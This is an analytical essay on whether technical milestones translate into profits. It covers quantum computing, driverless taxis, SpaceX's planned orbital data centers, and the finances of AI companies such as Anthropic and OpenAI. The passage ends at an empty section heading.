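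IBM, which had built the supercomputer, replied that the machine would need only two and a half days if it stored intermediate results on disk. IBM did not run the calculation, but others later showed that Google's estimate was much too high. In 2022 Chinese researchers reported doing a version of the calculation in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors, and by 2024 another Chinese team had brought the time below 90 seconds, faster than Sycamore. The quantum chip had done what Google said it did, but its advantage depended on how long ordinary computers took, and programmers kept finding ways to reduce that time.

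Google's next chip, Willow, announced on December 9, 2024, produced a more useful result. Qubits are so easily disturbed that long calculations fail. Engineers can spread one piece of information over a grid of qubits and correct the errors, but this works only if a larger grid removes more errors than its extra qubits introduce. Some skeptics had doubted that anyone would achieve this. On Willow, each step up in grid size cut the error rate by a factor of about 2.14.

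That gives a rough idea of how much hardware a useful machine needs. A grid of width d uses

number of qubits = 2d² − 1

Each step increases d by 2. The largest grid on Willow, with d = 7, had an error rate of 0.143% per cycle. That rate would have to fall 1,430-fold to reach one error in a million cycles, which would take ten more steps if each reduced errors as much as the steps on Willow did. The grid would then have d = 27 and need 1,457 qubits, about fourteen times as many as Willow has, to make one reliable qubit. Most of the valuable calculations would need hundreds or thousands of reliable qubits.

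The number of qubits a quantum computer is thought to need to break a widely used form of encryption has fallen, though. In 2019 researchers estimated it at 20 million ordinary qubits. In May 2025 one of them, Google's Craig Gidney, improved the method and cut the estimate to less than a million. Neither estimate covers what such a machine would cost or how many customers would pay to use it.

### Quantum shares rise and fall

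Quantum computing is a small part of the business of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so investors turned to companies that specialize in it, such as Rigetti, IonQ and D-Wave. Their shares were already rising before Willow and rose much further afterward. Rigetti's rose from about $1 to about $15 during 2024, which valued the company at several billion dollars. Its revenue for the year was $10.8 million. Willow was a competitor's chip, so it was evidence that the approach could work but not that Rigetti would be the company to profit.

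On January 7, 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that 15 years would be an early estimate for the arrival of very useful quantum computers, that 30 years would be a late one, and that many people would believe 20. The next day Rigetti's shares fell 45%, IonQ's 39% and D-Wave's 36%. Huang had no new experimental results, and his company sells the processors that quantum computers might partly replace. In June he said that the field was reaching an inflection point, and quantum shares jumped again.

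The January fall wasn't necessarily irrational. If investors want 8% a year, delaying a payoff by six or seven years lowers its present value by about 40%. Huang had not denied that the machines would work, but anyone who had expected them within ten years and now expected them in 20 had good reason to pay much less. It is harder to justify so many investors apparently having formed their view of the date on so little evidence that one remark could change it.

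High share prices helped the companies pay for research. D-Wave sold $150 million of new shares in January 2025. Rigetti had sold $100 million of shares in November 2024, at $2 each, just before the steepest part of the rise. At December's prices, it could have raised the same sum by selling about a seventh as many shares.

### DARPA's test of value against cost

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set up the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in 2024 to check the quantum computing industry's claims. The program investigates whether any design can lead by 2033 to a machine whose computational value exceeds its cost. This is a much better question for an investor than whether a quantum chip can beat a supercomputer at some task.

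The program has three stages. In Stage A, which lasts six months, a company has to convince DARPA's reviewers that its concept could plausibly lead to such a machine. Stage B is a year-long examination of the company's research plan, including its risks and how the company would reduce them. In Stage C, the government's own experts test whether the hardware works as the company says. A company can receive up to $1 million in the first stage, $15 million in the second and about $300 million in the third.

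On November 6, 2025, DARPA announced that 11 companies had entered Stage B, including IBM, IonQ and Quantinuum. Rigetti, which had taken part in Stage A, was not among them. Microsoft and PsiQuantum had already reached the final phase of an earlier DARPA program with a similar purpose. Entering Stage B shows that expert reviewers found a company's concept plausible. They have not found that the machine will be worth its cost, though a company's press release can easily give that impression.

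DARPA is better placed than most reviewers because it has no shares to sell and can accept a negative answer. But even a company that passes might not make money. A machine's value to the government, for instance in designing materials or breaking codes, may far exceed what its maker can charge. And "cost" may include building and running the machine but not the many years of research that investors have already paid for. A pass would be good evidence that each machine can earn more than it costs to build and run, but weaker evidence that investors will recover what they spent on developing it.

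### Driverless cars from the desert to the city

DARPA also started the modern race to build driverless cars. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself along a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle travelled a little over seven miles. In October 2005, only 19 months later, five vehicles showed the task was possible by finishing a similar course, and Stanford University's won $2 million. In November 2007 six vehicles finished a 60-mile course through a mock town, among other robots and cars with professional drivers.

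But the races could show very little about safety. If a car drives 60 miles without a serious failure, we can be 95% sure only that such failures happen less than once every 20 miles, by a standard statistical rule (divide three by the number of trials, in this case miles). American drivers have a fatal crash about once every 80 million miles. To learn whether its cars are safer than that, a company must drive them an enormous distance, and pay for the cars, staff and software in the meantime.

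Google hired several of the leading engineers and in 2009 started its own project, later named Waymo. Carmakers followed, partly because they feared that a rival would control the technology. Ford, General Motors and Tesla all missed the dates they announced. Ford promised in 2016 to have a car without a steering wheel in a ride service by 2021. General Motors, which bought the start-up Cruise that year, aimed for 2019. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

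Ford and Volkswagen put billions of dollars into Argo AI, a driverless-car company in Pittsburgh. Its cars were carrying passengers without a safety driver in Miami and Austin, at least in tests, when its backers closed it in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off". Ford's doubts were about how much time and money it would take to build a business, and it decided to spend the money on driver assistance systems that it could sell sooner.

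Cruise got further and was charging for driverless rides in San Francisco by 2022. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's permits after concluding that the company had withheld information about the dragging, and Cruise took all its cars off the road. In November 2023, the *New York Times* reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations staff for every car and that they had to help the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. A taxi company saves little by removing the driver if it needs more than one other employee per car. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, having spent more than $10 billion.

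### Waymo's rides, cars and losses

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and expanded slowly. It was giving 100,000 paid rides a week by August 2024, 250,000 by April 2025 and 400,000 by February 2026. At that point it operated in six American metropolitan areas and was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of the year. Waymo calculated from 127 million driverless miles that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Waymo has a clear interest in that result, but 127 million miles is enough to measure injuries, though not yet deaths.

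Customers also seem to value the product. The price-tracking company Obi compared San Francisco fares in the spring of 2025 and found that an average Waymo ride cost about $20, against $14 to $16 for Lyft and Uber. Many people therefore paid extra to ride without a driver, which is much stronger evidence of demand than a survey or a soft order. Some may have paid for the novelty, but that explanation becomes less likely as the number of rides grows.

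Staffing has also improved. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. This isn't directly comparable with the figure for Cruise, which included other operations staff, but at that ratio remote assistants add little to the cost of each ride.

Waymo doesn't publish the cost of its cars, but outside estimates for its electric Jaguars, including sensors and computers, run to $150,000 or more. If 3,000 cars give 400,000 rides a week, each does about 19 a day. Repaying $150,000 per car over five years with an 8% return would take about $5.40 a ride, or roughly a quarter of the fare. The rest has to cover charging, cleaning, depots, insurance, repairs and staff before Waymo makes any profit. Its newer vehicles use fewer sensors, with 13 cameras instead of 29, which should lower the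 cost.

In China the cars are already much cheaper. Baidu put the price of its latest robotaxi at about $28,000, which on the same assumptions would come to about $1 a ride, though Chinese fares are also far lower. In November 2025 its competitor Pony.ai reported that its newest cars in Guangzhou were each covering their own costs, at about 23 rides a day. That calculation leaves out research and head office costs, and the company as a whole was still losing money.

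Waymo has not shown that it makes a profit. Alphabet reports Waymo's results together with those of several other ventures, and in 2025 this group had an operating loss of about $7.5 billion on revenue of about $1.5 billion. The loss included a $2.1 billion charge for Waymo employees' pay, linked to the company's rising valuation. Some of the remaining loss came from expansion that may bring in money later, so the loss shows that Alphabet is still funding the business but not that Waymo loses money on each ride.

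In February 2026 investors put another $16 billion into Waymo, at a valuation of $126 billion. If the company eventually clears $5 a ride after paying for the car and all its running costs, it would need about 9 million rides a week to repay the $16 billion over ten years with an 8% return. That is 23 times as many as it was giving that month. This calculation ignores the more than $11 billion Waymo had raised in earlier rounds and whatever Alphabet had spent before those. Uber handles more than 250 million trips and deliveries a week worldwide, so 9 million is plausible for a successful company. Whether $5 is plausible depends on how far fares fall once Tesla, Amazon's Zoox and others compete for the same passengers.

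## Data centers in orbit: a claim now being tested

SpaceX's orbital data centers have no customers and no equipment in service, so anyone judging them has to rely on rocket tests, cost models and what the company has told regulators. Outsiders can estimate what a Waymo ride costs, by comparison, because Waymo already has cars on the road and paying passengers.

### From Davos to a license

In January 2026 Musk told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "the lowest-cost place to put AI will be space" within two years, or maybe three. Later that month SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' radio links, for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites. On February 2 SpaceX acquired xAI, an AI business that could use the satellites.

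SpaceX was more cautious in the prospectus for the June share sale. It warned that the project "may not achieve commercial viability" and said it expected to begin deploying the satellites "as early as 2028". The two years in which Musk said orbit would become the cheapest place for AI end in January 2028, possibly before any of the satellites are deployed. SpaceX also uses the refuted-skeptic argument in the prospectus. It claims a record of "achieving what many have deemed impossible" and lists achievements such as landing a booster and carrying astronauts. The list ends with the claim that SpaceX is the only company capable of building orbital AI computing at scale, which it had not yet done.

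SpaceX sold its shares at $135 each on June 11. They closed at $161.11 the next day, their first day of trading, valuing the company at about $2.1 trillion, according to *Live updates from SpaceX IPO debut* (Gioino, 2026).

On November 25 the FCC approved the constellation, which SpaceX calls Starmind. The early deadlines are generous. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 25, 2033, a tenth of the total two years later, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040.

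*SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit* (Canales, 2026) adds that the FCC did not require SpaceX to post a bond that it would forfeit if it missed its deadlines. The agency also accepted the company's plan for avoiding space debris only for satellites below 600 km, although nearly all of them would orbit higher, and said that judging commercial viability was not its role. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company whose objection the FCC rejected, but these terms are public record. Like an airline's option on Concorde, the license commits its holder to very little. It removes a legal obstacle but provides no evidence about cost or demand.

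### What has reached orbit

SpaceX had not announced the launch of any Starmind satellite by the start of December 2026. Other organizations have shown that AI chips can work in space on a small scale. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia data center chip, and a Chinese constellation of 12 satellites has run one of Alibaba's language models. However, a single chip produces too little heat and needs too little power to test the design of a data center.

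In October, *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) suggested that SpaceX's satellite-based computing might arrive by 2027, a year earlier than the prospectus said. On December 1, Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a version of its latest computing platform that it redesigned for space with SpaceX, according to *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026). *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that the platform will go into Starmind satellites. Nvidia's involvement makes the engineering more credible, but it is weaker evidence that orbital data centers will be profitable, because Nvidia makes money on its chips whether or not the buyers do.

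The more important tests so far have been of Starship, the rocket that would carry the satellites. On September 28 it reached orbit for the first time and released 26 of the new Starlink V3 satellites. Boyle (2026) reports in *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* that one of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early, and that SpaceX cut the flight short after nearly two orbits.

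On November 13 SpaceX launched another 26 satellites and tried for the first time to catch both stages of a single flight with the launch tower's mechanical arms. The booster failed to return to the tower and came down in the Gulf of Mexico, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). The upper stage flew for 22.5 hours before the tower caught it, the first time a tower had caught an upper stage (Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026)).

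SpaceX's catch of its upper stage matters more to the cost of orbital computing than any chip in space. SpaceX had already caught boosters, but unlike them, the upper stage returns from orbit, as the Space Shuttle did. SpaceX will have to fly the recovered stage again, and quickly, before anyone can tell whether it needs as much work between flights as the Shuttle did or as little as a Falcon 9 booster.

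### Sunlight, power and heat

The best independent case for putting data centers in orbit comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. Its May 2026 paper, *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026), argues mainly that a solar panel produces three to five times as much energy in orbit as it would at a good site on the ground. A satellite can follow the line between day and night so that it is almost always in sunlight and needs few batteries. Each square meter of its panels receives about 1,220 to 1,290 watts on average, against 270 to 410 on the ground, where night and weather interrupt the sunlight.

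Satellites also avoid the wait for a connection to the power grid, which could be worth a great deal. The AI company Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 processors in and near Memphis, or $46,000 a year for each. If a processor and its supporting equipment draw 1.5 kilowatts, that is about $31,000 per kilowatt a year. A company that would otherwise wait a year for power could reasonably pay a large premium to start sooner.

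But the queue is easier to avoid than this suggests. SpaceX's AI business got around it in Memphis by installing gas turbines, and others are doing the same, though turbine makers now have long backlogs. The evidence on waiting times is also weaker than it first appeared, because the five-year figure in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* was for power plants waiting to join the grid, not data centers. Forethought corrected the source after readers pointed this out.

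Musk mocked the cooling objection in August, and he has a point. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it from large panels. A panel at 20°C can shed roughly 600 watts per square meter, so 100 kilowatts of computing needs about 170 square meters of panel, which is large but possible. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, New Atlas, 2026) gives the length of a Starmind satellite as 70 to 75 meters.

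The harder problem is the weight of the radiators. Those on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so each kilowatt would need 77 kilograms of radiator. Forethought estimates that carbon-fiber panels with better coatings could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram if they ran warmer, which would cut the weight to 3 to 6 kilograms. Engineers have shown each of these improvements separately but have never combined them on this scale. SpaceX is aiming for a satellite that weighs no more than 10 kilograms per kilowatt, including its solar panels, computers and engines. A heavier radiator would still work, but the satellite would cost more to launch.

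### What it costs to launch a kilowatt

Launch cost per kilowatt is the price of carrying a kilogram to orbit multiplied by the satellite's weight per kilowatt:

launch cost per kilowatt = price per kilogram × 1,000 / kilowatts per tonne

Estimates differ even for today's launch price. The prospectus cites a NASA figure of about $2,700 per kilogram for Falcon 9, while Forethought uses about $1,500, which is probably for the larger Falcon Heavy. Dividing Falcon 9's old advertised price of $62 million by its maximum load of 23 tonnes gives about $2,700 per kilogram. Dividing Falcon Heavy's advertised price of $97 million by its maximum load of 64 tonnes gives about $1,500.

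Both figures understate the price per kilogram, because they assume a full load and the maximum payload, which SpaceX can reach only by throwing the boosters away. But they are based on what customers pay, and SpaceX would launch its own satellites at cost. If a Falcon 9 with a used booster costs the company $28 million and carries 16 tonnes, SpaceX pays about $1,750 per kilogram. So $1,500 is a fair estimate of what SpaceX pays now, and $2,700 is closer to what a customer pays.

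The prospectus gives the satellites' planned power as "over 100 kilowatts" per tonne. In case they fall short of that, the table also shows a satellite that produces 70 kilowatts per tonne.

| Price per kilogram | Launch cost per kilowatt, at 100 kilowatts per tonne | Launch cost per kilowatt, at 70 kilowatts per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| $2,700 | $27,000 | $38,600 |
| $1,500 | $15,000 | $21,400 |
| $500 | $5,000 | $7,100 |
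| $250 | $2,500 | $3,600 |
| $185 | $1,850 | $2,600 |
| $50 | $500 | $700 |

SpaceX hopes that Starship will cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99% from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, which gives the $185 figure. A Starship carrying its planned 100 tonnes would have to cost no more than $18.5 million a flight. In February 2022 Musk said he was highly confident that a flight would cost less than $10 million within two or three years. That deadline passed before the rocket had reached orbit, which fits the record of late deliveries that PitchBook found. Starship's first two loads were less than half of the 60 V3 satellites that SpaceX expects it to carry, and flying half empty doubles the cost per kilogram.

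Gradual improvement is unlikely to lower launch costs enough. Engineers often measure falling costs by a learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. If the rate for launches is 20%, going from $1,500 per kilogram to $250 would take eight doublings. SpaceX had put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit by March 2026, so it would need to launch 1.9 million tonnes, or about 19,000 full Starships. Reusing the whole rocket could lower the cost much faster, because it removes the largest expense at once. SpaceX warns in its risk factors that AI satellites at scale "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling".

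### Cheap power and cheap computing

Parrack and Moorhouse find that solar power in orbit would match the cost of off-grid power on the ground at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram, and would be cheaper than any current source on the ground at about $50. These thresholds are for electricity, but they are easily mistaken for the launch prices at which the whole data center becomes cheaper. Google's paper on its orbital project, Suncatcher, has been misread in the same way. It suggests that launch prices could fall below $200 per kilogram in the mid-2030s, but *The $200/kg Threshold* points out that Google compared only the cost of launching satellites with the electricity bill on the ground.

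Orbit looks competitive sooner than that if you leave out the cost of the satellite itself. At $500 per kilogram, launch would cost $5,000 to $7,100 per kilowatt, compared with low estimates of $7,000 to $8,000 per kilowatt for building a data center on the ground, without its chips.

A ground data center's building, power supply and cooling can serve several generations of chips over 20 years, while a satellite might last five. At an 8% return, a ground facility that costs $7,500 per kilowatt has to earn about $760 per kilowatt a year, and electricity at eight cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $700. To match that total of about $1,460 a year over a five-year life, an orbital facility with no electricity bill can cost at most about $5,800 per kilowatt, including the satellite and its launch.

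At today's $1,500 per kilogram, the launch alone costs more than twice that. At $250, about $3,300 is left for the satellite. Forethought's model seems to allow about $4 billion for the hardware of a one-gigawatt fleet, or $4,000 per kilowatt, excluding solar panels and radiators. A reader of *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* on another forum thought even this was too little to pay for engines, steering, laser links, batteries and assembly. On these figures, orbit loses at $250 per kilogram, and at $50 it would win only if the panels and radiators were very cheap. In Forethought's own comparison of total costs, orbit becomes competitive at about $100 per kilogram if the computers and cooling also become lighter.

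Estimates of the present gap vary because they count different things. Excluding chips, a watt of capacity costs about $75 in orbit and $17 on the ground, according to Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026), so orbit is about four and a half times as expensive. Canales reviewed four independent models and found that orbit was between one and a half and more than three times as expensive. The two results are compatible because chips cost roughly the same in either place, so including them lowers the ratio. If chips add $35 a watt to both of Futurum's figures, the ratio falls to about 2.1.

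The price of chips also limits how much cheap energy can save. At $35,000 per kilowatt over five years, chips cost about $8,800 a year, so the $700 of electricity is only about 7% of the total cost on the ground. A company that got free solar power but made its chips a tenth less useful in the process would be worse off.

### Broken chips, slow links and debris

Satellites could easily make chips a tenth less useful, because nobody can repair them. Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, a rate it derived from Meta's experience of training a large model. On the ground a technician replaces them. In orbit, after five years,

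share of chips still working = 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62

The other 38% would be dead, and the panels and radiators that served them would be useless. SpaceX plans to test chips on the ground first, so that those with early faults never fly, and to move work from failed satellites to others. This should help, though radiation in space could raise the failure rate. A few years of data from working satellites would settle the question.

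Even chips that keep working lose value as better ones appear. An operator can put new chips into an old building on the ground, but to upgrade in orbit it has to launch another satellite, with new solar panels and radiators.

The speed of the links between satellites limits what customers could do with the satellites. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and a ground data center connects them with short cables. Parrack and Moorhouse expect early orbital data centers to be limited to inference, which means running models that are already trained. The prospectus names inference as the intended market, and it is a large one. But a company that trains models would still need data centers on the ground, and it could run inference in those too.

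The cost of debris is harder to estimate. Below 600 km, the thin upper atmosphere drags a dead satellite down within years, but at 1,000 km a dead satellite can stay in orbit for centuries. In 2025, Starlink satellites made more than 1,000 maneuvers a day to avoid collisions. A million satellites would be about a hundred times as many as Starlink had in early 2026, and they would make more than 100,000 maneuvers a day even if maneuvers rose only in proportion. Starmind's radiators may also carry liquid coolant, which could leak if a small piece of debris hit them. If the FCC never approves the higher orbits, SpaceX will have to fit its satellites into the crowded space below 600 km or build far fewer.

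The number of launches may limit the fleet before debris does. SpaceX says it aims to add 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, that would take a million tonnes a year, or 10,000 full Starships, about 27 a day. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared. If all of them carried data center satellites, they would add about 1.45 gigawatts a year. That would be a substantial business, since SpaceX's data centers around Memphis total about one gigawatt, but it is less than 2% of the goal.

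### What the share price includes

A share of SpaceX is a stake in its rockets, Starlink, the social network X, the Grok AI models, data centers on the ground and everything the company may do later. SpaceX's valuation is therefore not clear evidence that investors believe in orbital data centers, though it is sometimes taken that way.

By a rough calculation, investors were paying mostly for future businesses. Even at a hundred times its 2025 operating profit, Starlink's segment would be worth about $440 billion, which leaves more than $1.3 trillion of the $1.77 trillion valuation at which SpaceX sold its shares. The company points to AI as the reason, estimating that AI makes up $26.5 trillion of the $28.5 trillion a year in markets where it could compete. Of that AI figure, $22.7 trillion is for business software and services, which don't depend on where the computers are.

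The part of SpaceX's AI business that already has revenue is on the ground. Anthropic's contract is worth $15 billion a year until May 2029, almost five times what the AI segment earned in 2025. At ten times annual revenue, the contract would account for $150 billion of SpaceX's value. That multiple may be too high, since either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the first three months. But because the customer is paying, the contract is still much better evidence of demand than anything in orbit.

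This leaves more than $1 trillion for Starlink's growth, Starship, Grok and orbital computing, and the share price doesn't show how to divide it among them. Analysts who publish a figure for each business have to choose the multiples themselves. Valuing Starlink at 200 times its profit instead of 100 reduces the amount that orbital computing might account for by another $440 billion. Movements in the price don't help much either. SpaceX gained about $330 billion in value on its first day of trading, though investors learned nothing new that day about the cost of computing in space.

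Even if the part of the valuation that comes from orbital data centers were known, it would be hard to interpret, because $300 billion could be the price of a 10% chance of a business worth $3 trillion or a 60% chance of one worth $500 billion.

Musk has a strong personal incentive to build the data centers. About 302 million of his restricted shares, worth $41 billion at the offering price, become fully his only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and completes data centers beyond Earth capable of 100 terawatts of computing a year, a thousand times the goal of 100 gigawatts. The award's conditions don't require the data centers to make a profit.

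### A competitor that keeps changing

Orbital data centers will have to compete with the ones companies are building on the ground when the satellites are ready. Futurum Group argues that ground costs are rising fast enough to make orbit more competitive. If its estimate of $17,000 per kilowatt is right, rather than the $7,500 used above, an orbital facility could cost about $9,700 per kilowatt and still compete. At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, that would leave $7,200 per kilowatt for the satellite instead of $3,300. The cost of building on the ground could therefore matter as much to SpaceX's plan as the cost of launch.

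Several trends favor building data centers on the ground, however. Solar panels and batteries keep getting cheaper, which lowers the cost of off-grid power that orbital data centers have to match. Construction can also be much faster than the usual two years for a large site. SpaceX started up the first part of its second Memphis data center in 91 days, and its own success on the ground weakens the argument that AI has to move to orbit.

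The cost of putting data centers in orbit should fall too. Satellite equipment is at an early stage of mass production, and launch costs per unit of computing could drop by as much as 80% by 2035, according to Bain & Company's *Orbital Data Centers Beyond the Grid*. An 80% drop would cut today's launch cost of $15,000 per kilowatt to $3,000, roughly equivalent to a launch price of $300 per kilogram. In *To Boldly Go*, SemiAnalysis also accepts that orbital data centers could grow one day, but finds that with today's technology they cost several times more than data centers on the ground.

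Parrack and Moorhouse expect orbital data centers to match the cost of today's ground data centers within three to five years if Starship stays on schedule. They expect orbit to provide little of the world's AI computing before 2030, but consider it credible that much of the new construction could be in space during the 2030s. Their forecast is much more favorable to Musk than the skeptics' views, but its earliest date, May 2029, is a few months after the latest date he gave at Davos.

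## Artificial intelligence: proven abilities and unproven returns

Unlike data centers in orbit, AI has paying customers and published accounts, and it has already done much of what skeptics doubted it could do. A few years ago, many researchers thought language models would never find important new mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. A computer checked the proof, and researchers posted simpler versions within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounted that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also made with AI.

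Proving theorems earns very little. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about what Anthropic spends every eight minutes. Companies pay a great deal for AI that can write software and do office work, but that does not show they will pay enough to recover the cost of the chips and data centers.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and lose

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in the autumn of 2026 so that it could sell shares to the public. Its revenue from July to September was twelve times that of a year earlier, but growth had slowed from 144% in the previous quarter to 47%, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI is still private, so the public learns its figures mostly from newspapers that have seen what it tells investors.

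| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating result | loss of $0.6 billion | loss of $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | profit of $2.5 billion | loss of about $10.9 billion |

The adjusted results leave out some costs, such as pay in shares. In a filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic attributed its operating loss mainly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting effect of the company's rising value.

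OpenAI lost $21 billion on revenue of $13 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Its adjusted loss fell from roughly $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to about $1.09 in the third. But *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier. Annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year, is easy to inflate. In October, OpenAI gave investors a figure $20 billion lower than one it had given a month before.

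Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, while OpenAI was struggling to close a $20 billion round, Landymore reports. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has promised to spend $750 billion on computing by 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* figure of about $278 billion for the total cash OpenAI will need from 2026 to 2030. After the $45 billion for 2026, that leaves an average of $58 billion a year through 2030, less any cash it already has.

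### What the landlords spend

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computers from companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX. Those companies pay for the buildings and chips, so most of the capital at risk belongs to them or their lenders.

At the start of 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, and Google's parent, Alphabet, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. Meta, which builds mostly for its own use, forecast $115 billion to $135 billion. According to *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026), SpaceX spent $19.6 billion in the third quarter and told analysts to expect $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth.

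The spending forecasts from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta add up to roughly $500 billion. Repaying that over five years with an 8% return would take about $125 billion a year above running costs. Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in about $108 billion a year from all their customers, before paying their own costs. This comparison makes the three companies' position look worse than it is, because buildings outlast chips and some of the money is for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. The three also use AI in their own products and rent computers to thousands of other companies. But if they spend as much again next year, the annual sum they need doubles.

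Investors have begun to worry about AI's unproven returns. The Straits Times reports that technology shares fell sharply in late October after the large companies reported huge investments without clear signs of a return (*Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026).

### Following a dollar from customer to chip maker

Because Anthropic and SpaceX both publish accounts, outsiders can trace part of where customers' money goes. The research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.86 billion. SpaceX disclosed that an unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of its revenue, or about $5.03 billion. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026).

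| July to September 2026 | Total | For each dollar Anthropic took in |
|---|---|---|
| Customers paid Anthropic | $16.96 billion | $1.00 |
| Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure | $9.86 billion | $0.58 |
| SpaceX received from Anthropic | $5.03 billion | $0.30 |
| SpaceX received from all AI customers and advertisers | $7.56 billion | $0.45 |
| SpaceX invested in AI data centers and equipment | $16.44 billion | $0.97 |

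If chips cost $35,000 per kilowatt and the rest of a data center $17,000, as in the orbital comparison, about two-thirds of SpaceX's investment went to chip makers. They would have received about 65 cents for each dollar Anthropic took in, more than twice what Anthropic paid SpaceX. SpaceX's AI revenue covered less than half of its AI investment, even before running costs. The rest had to come from Starlink, shareholders and lenders.

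Companies that rent out AI chips normally spend more than they earn during construction, since each chip should bring in rent for years. But this makes a chip maker's sales a poor measure of what final customers are paying for AI. Those sales depend on how much the rental companies expect to earn and how much investors will lend them in the meantime.

SpaceX's AI revenue comes largely from renting out computers, though the company doesn't publish the exact share. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) divides the revenue into $538 million from advertising and $7.02 billion from "solutions and infrastructure". The second category combines computing contracts with sales of the Grok models and of Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX bought this year. Anthropic accounts for $5.03 billion, two-thirds of the segment's total revenue. The other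 $2 billion or so in the second category comes from Grok, Cursor and the remaining computing customers, which include Google, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*.

### Customers' money and investors' money

Customers now pay for most of what Anthropic spends. By Sacra's figures, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, so the rent it paid SpaceX came from people and companies using Claude. OpenAI spent about $21 billion in the third quarter on the adjusted measure and took in about $10 billion, so investors supplied roughly 52% of the money it spent. A company that rents computers to OpenAI records all of the rent as revenue, but about half of it will stop if investors stop funding OpenAI.

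Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip maker AMD agreed to put a combined $26 billion into its share sale, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, and Anthropic relies on computing systems from Nvidia, Google and AMD. When a chip maker buys shares in a company that then buys its chips, part of the chip maker's revenue is its own money coming back. The chip maker loses nothing if the shares keep their value, but the chip sale is weaker evidence of demand than one to a customer that raised the money elsewhere.

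The same dollar can also count as revenue several times. When a programmer pays for Cursor and uses Claude through it, Cursor pays Anthropic, Anthropic pays SpaceX for computers, and SpaceX, which owns Cursor, pays Nvidia for chips. Adding up AI companies' sales to show that the boom is paying for itself therefore overstates how much final customers spend.

Craig Moffett, a telecommunications analyst, argues that the boom ultimately needs businesses outside the technology industry to pay for AI. EconoTimes reports that SpaceX doesn't disclose how much of its AI revenue comes from such businesses.

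### How firm the contracts are

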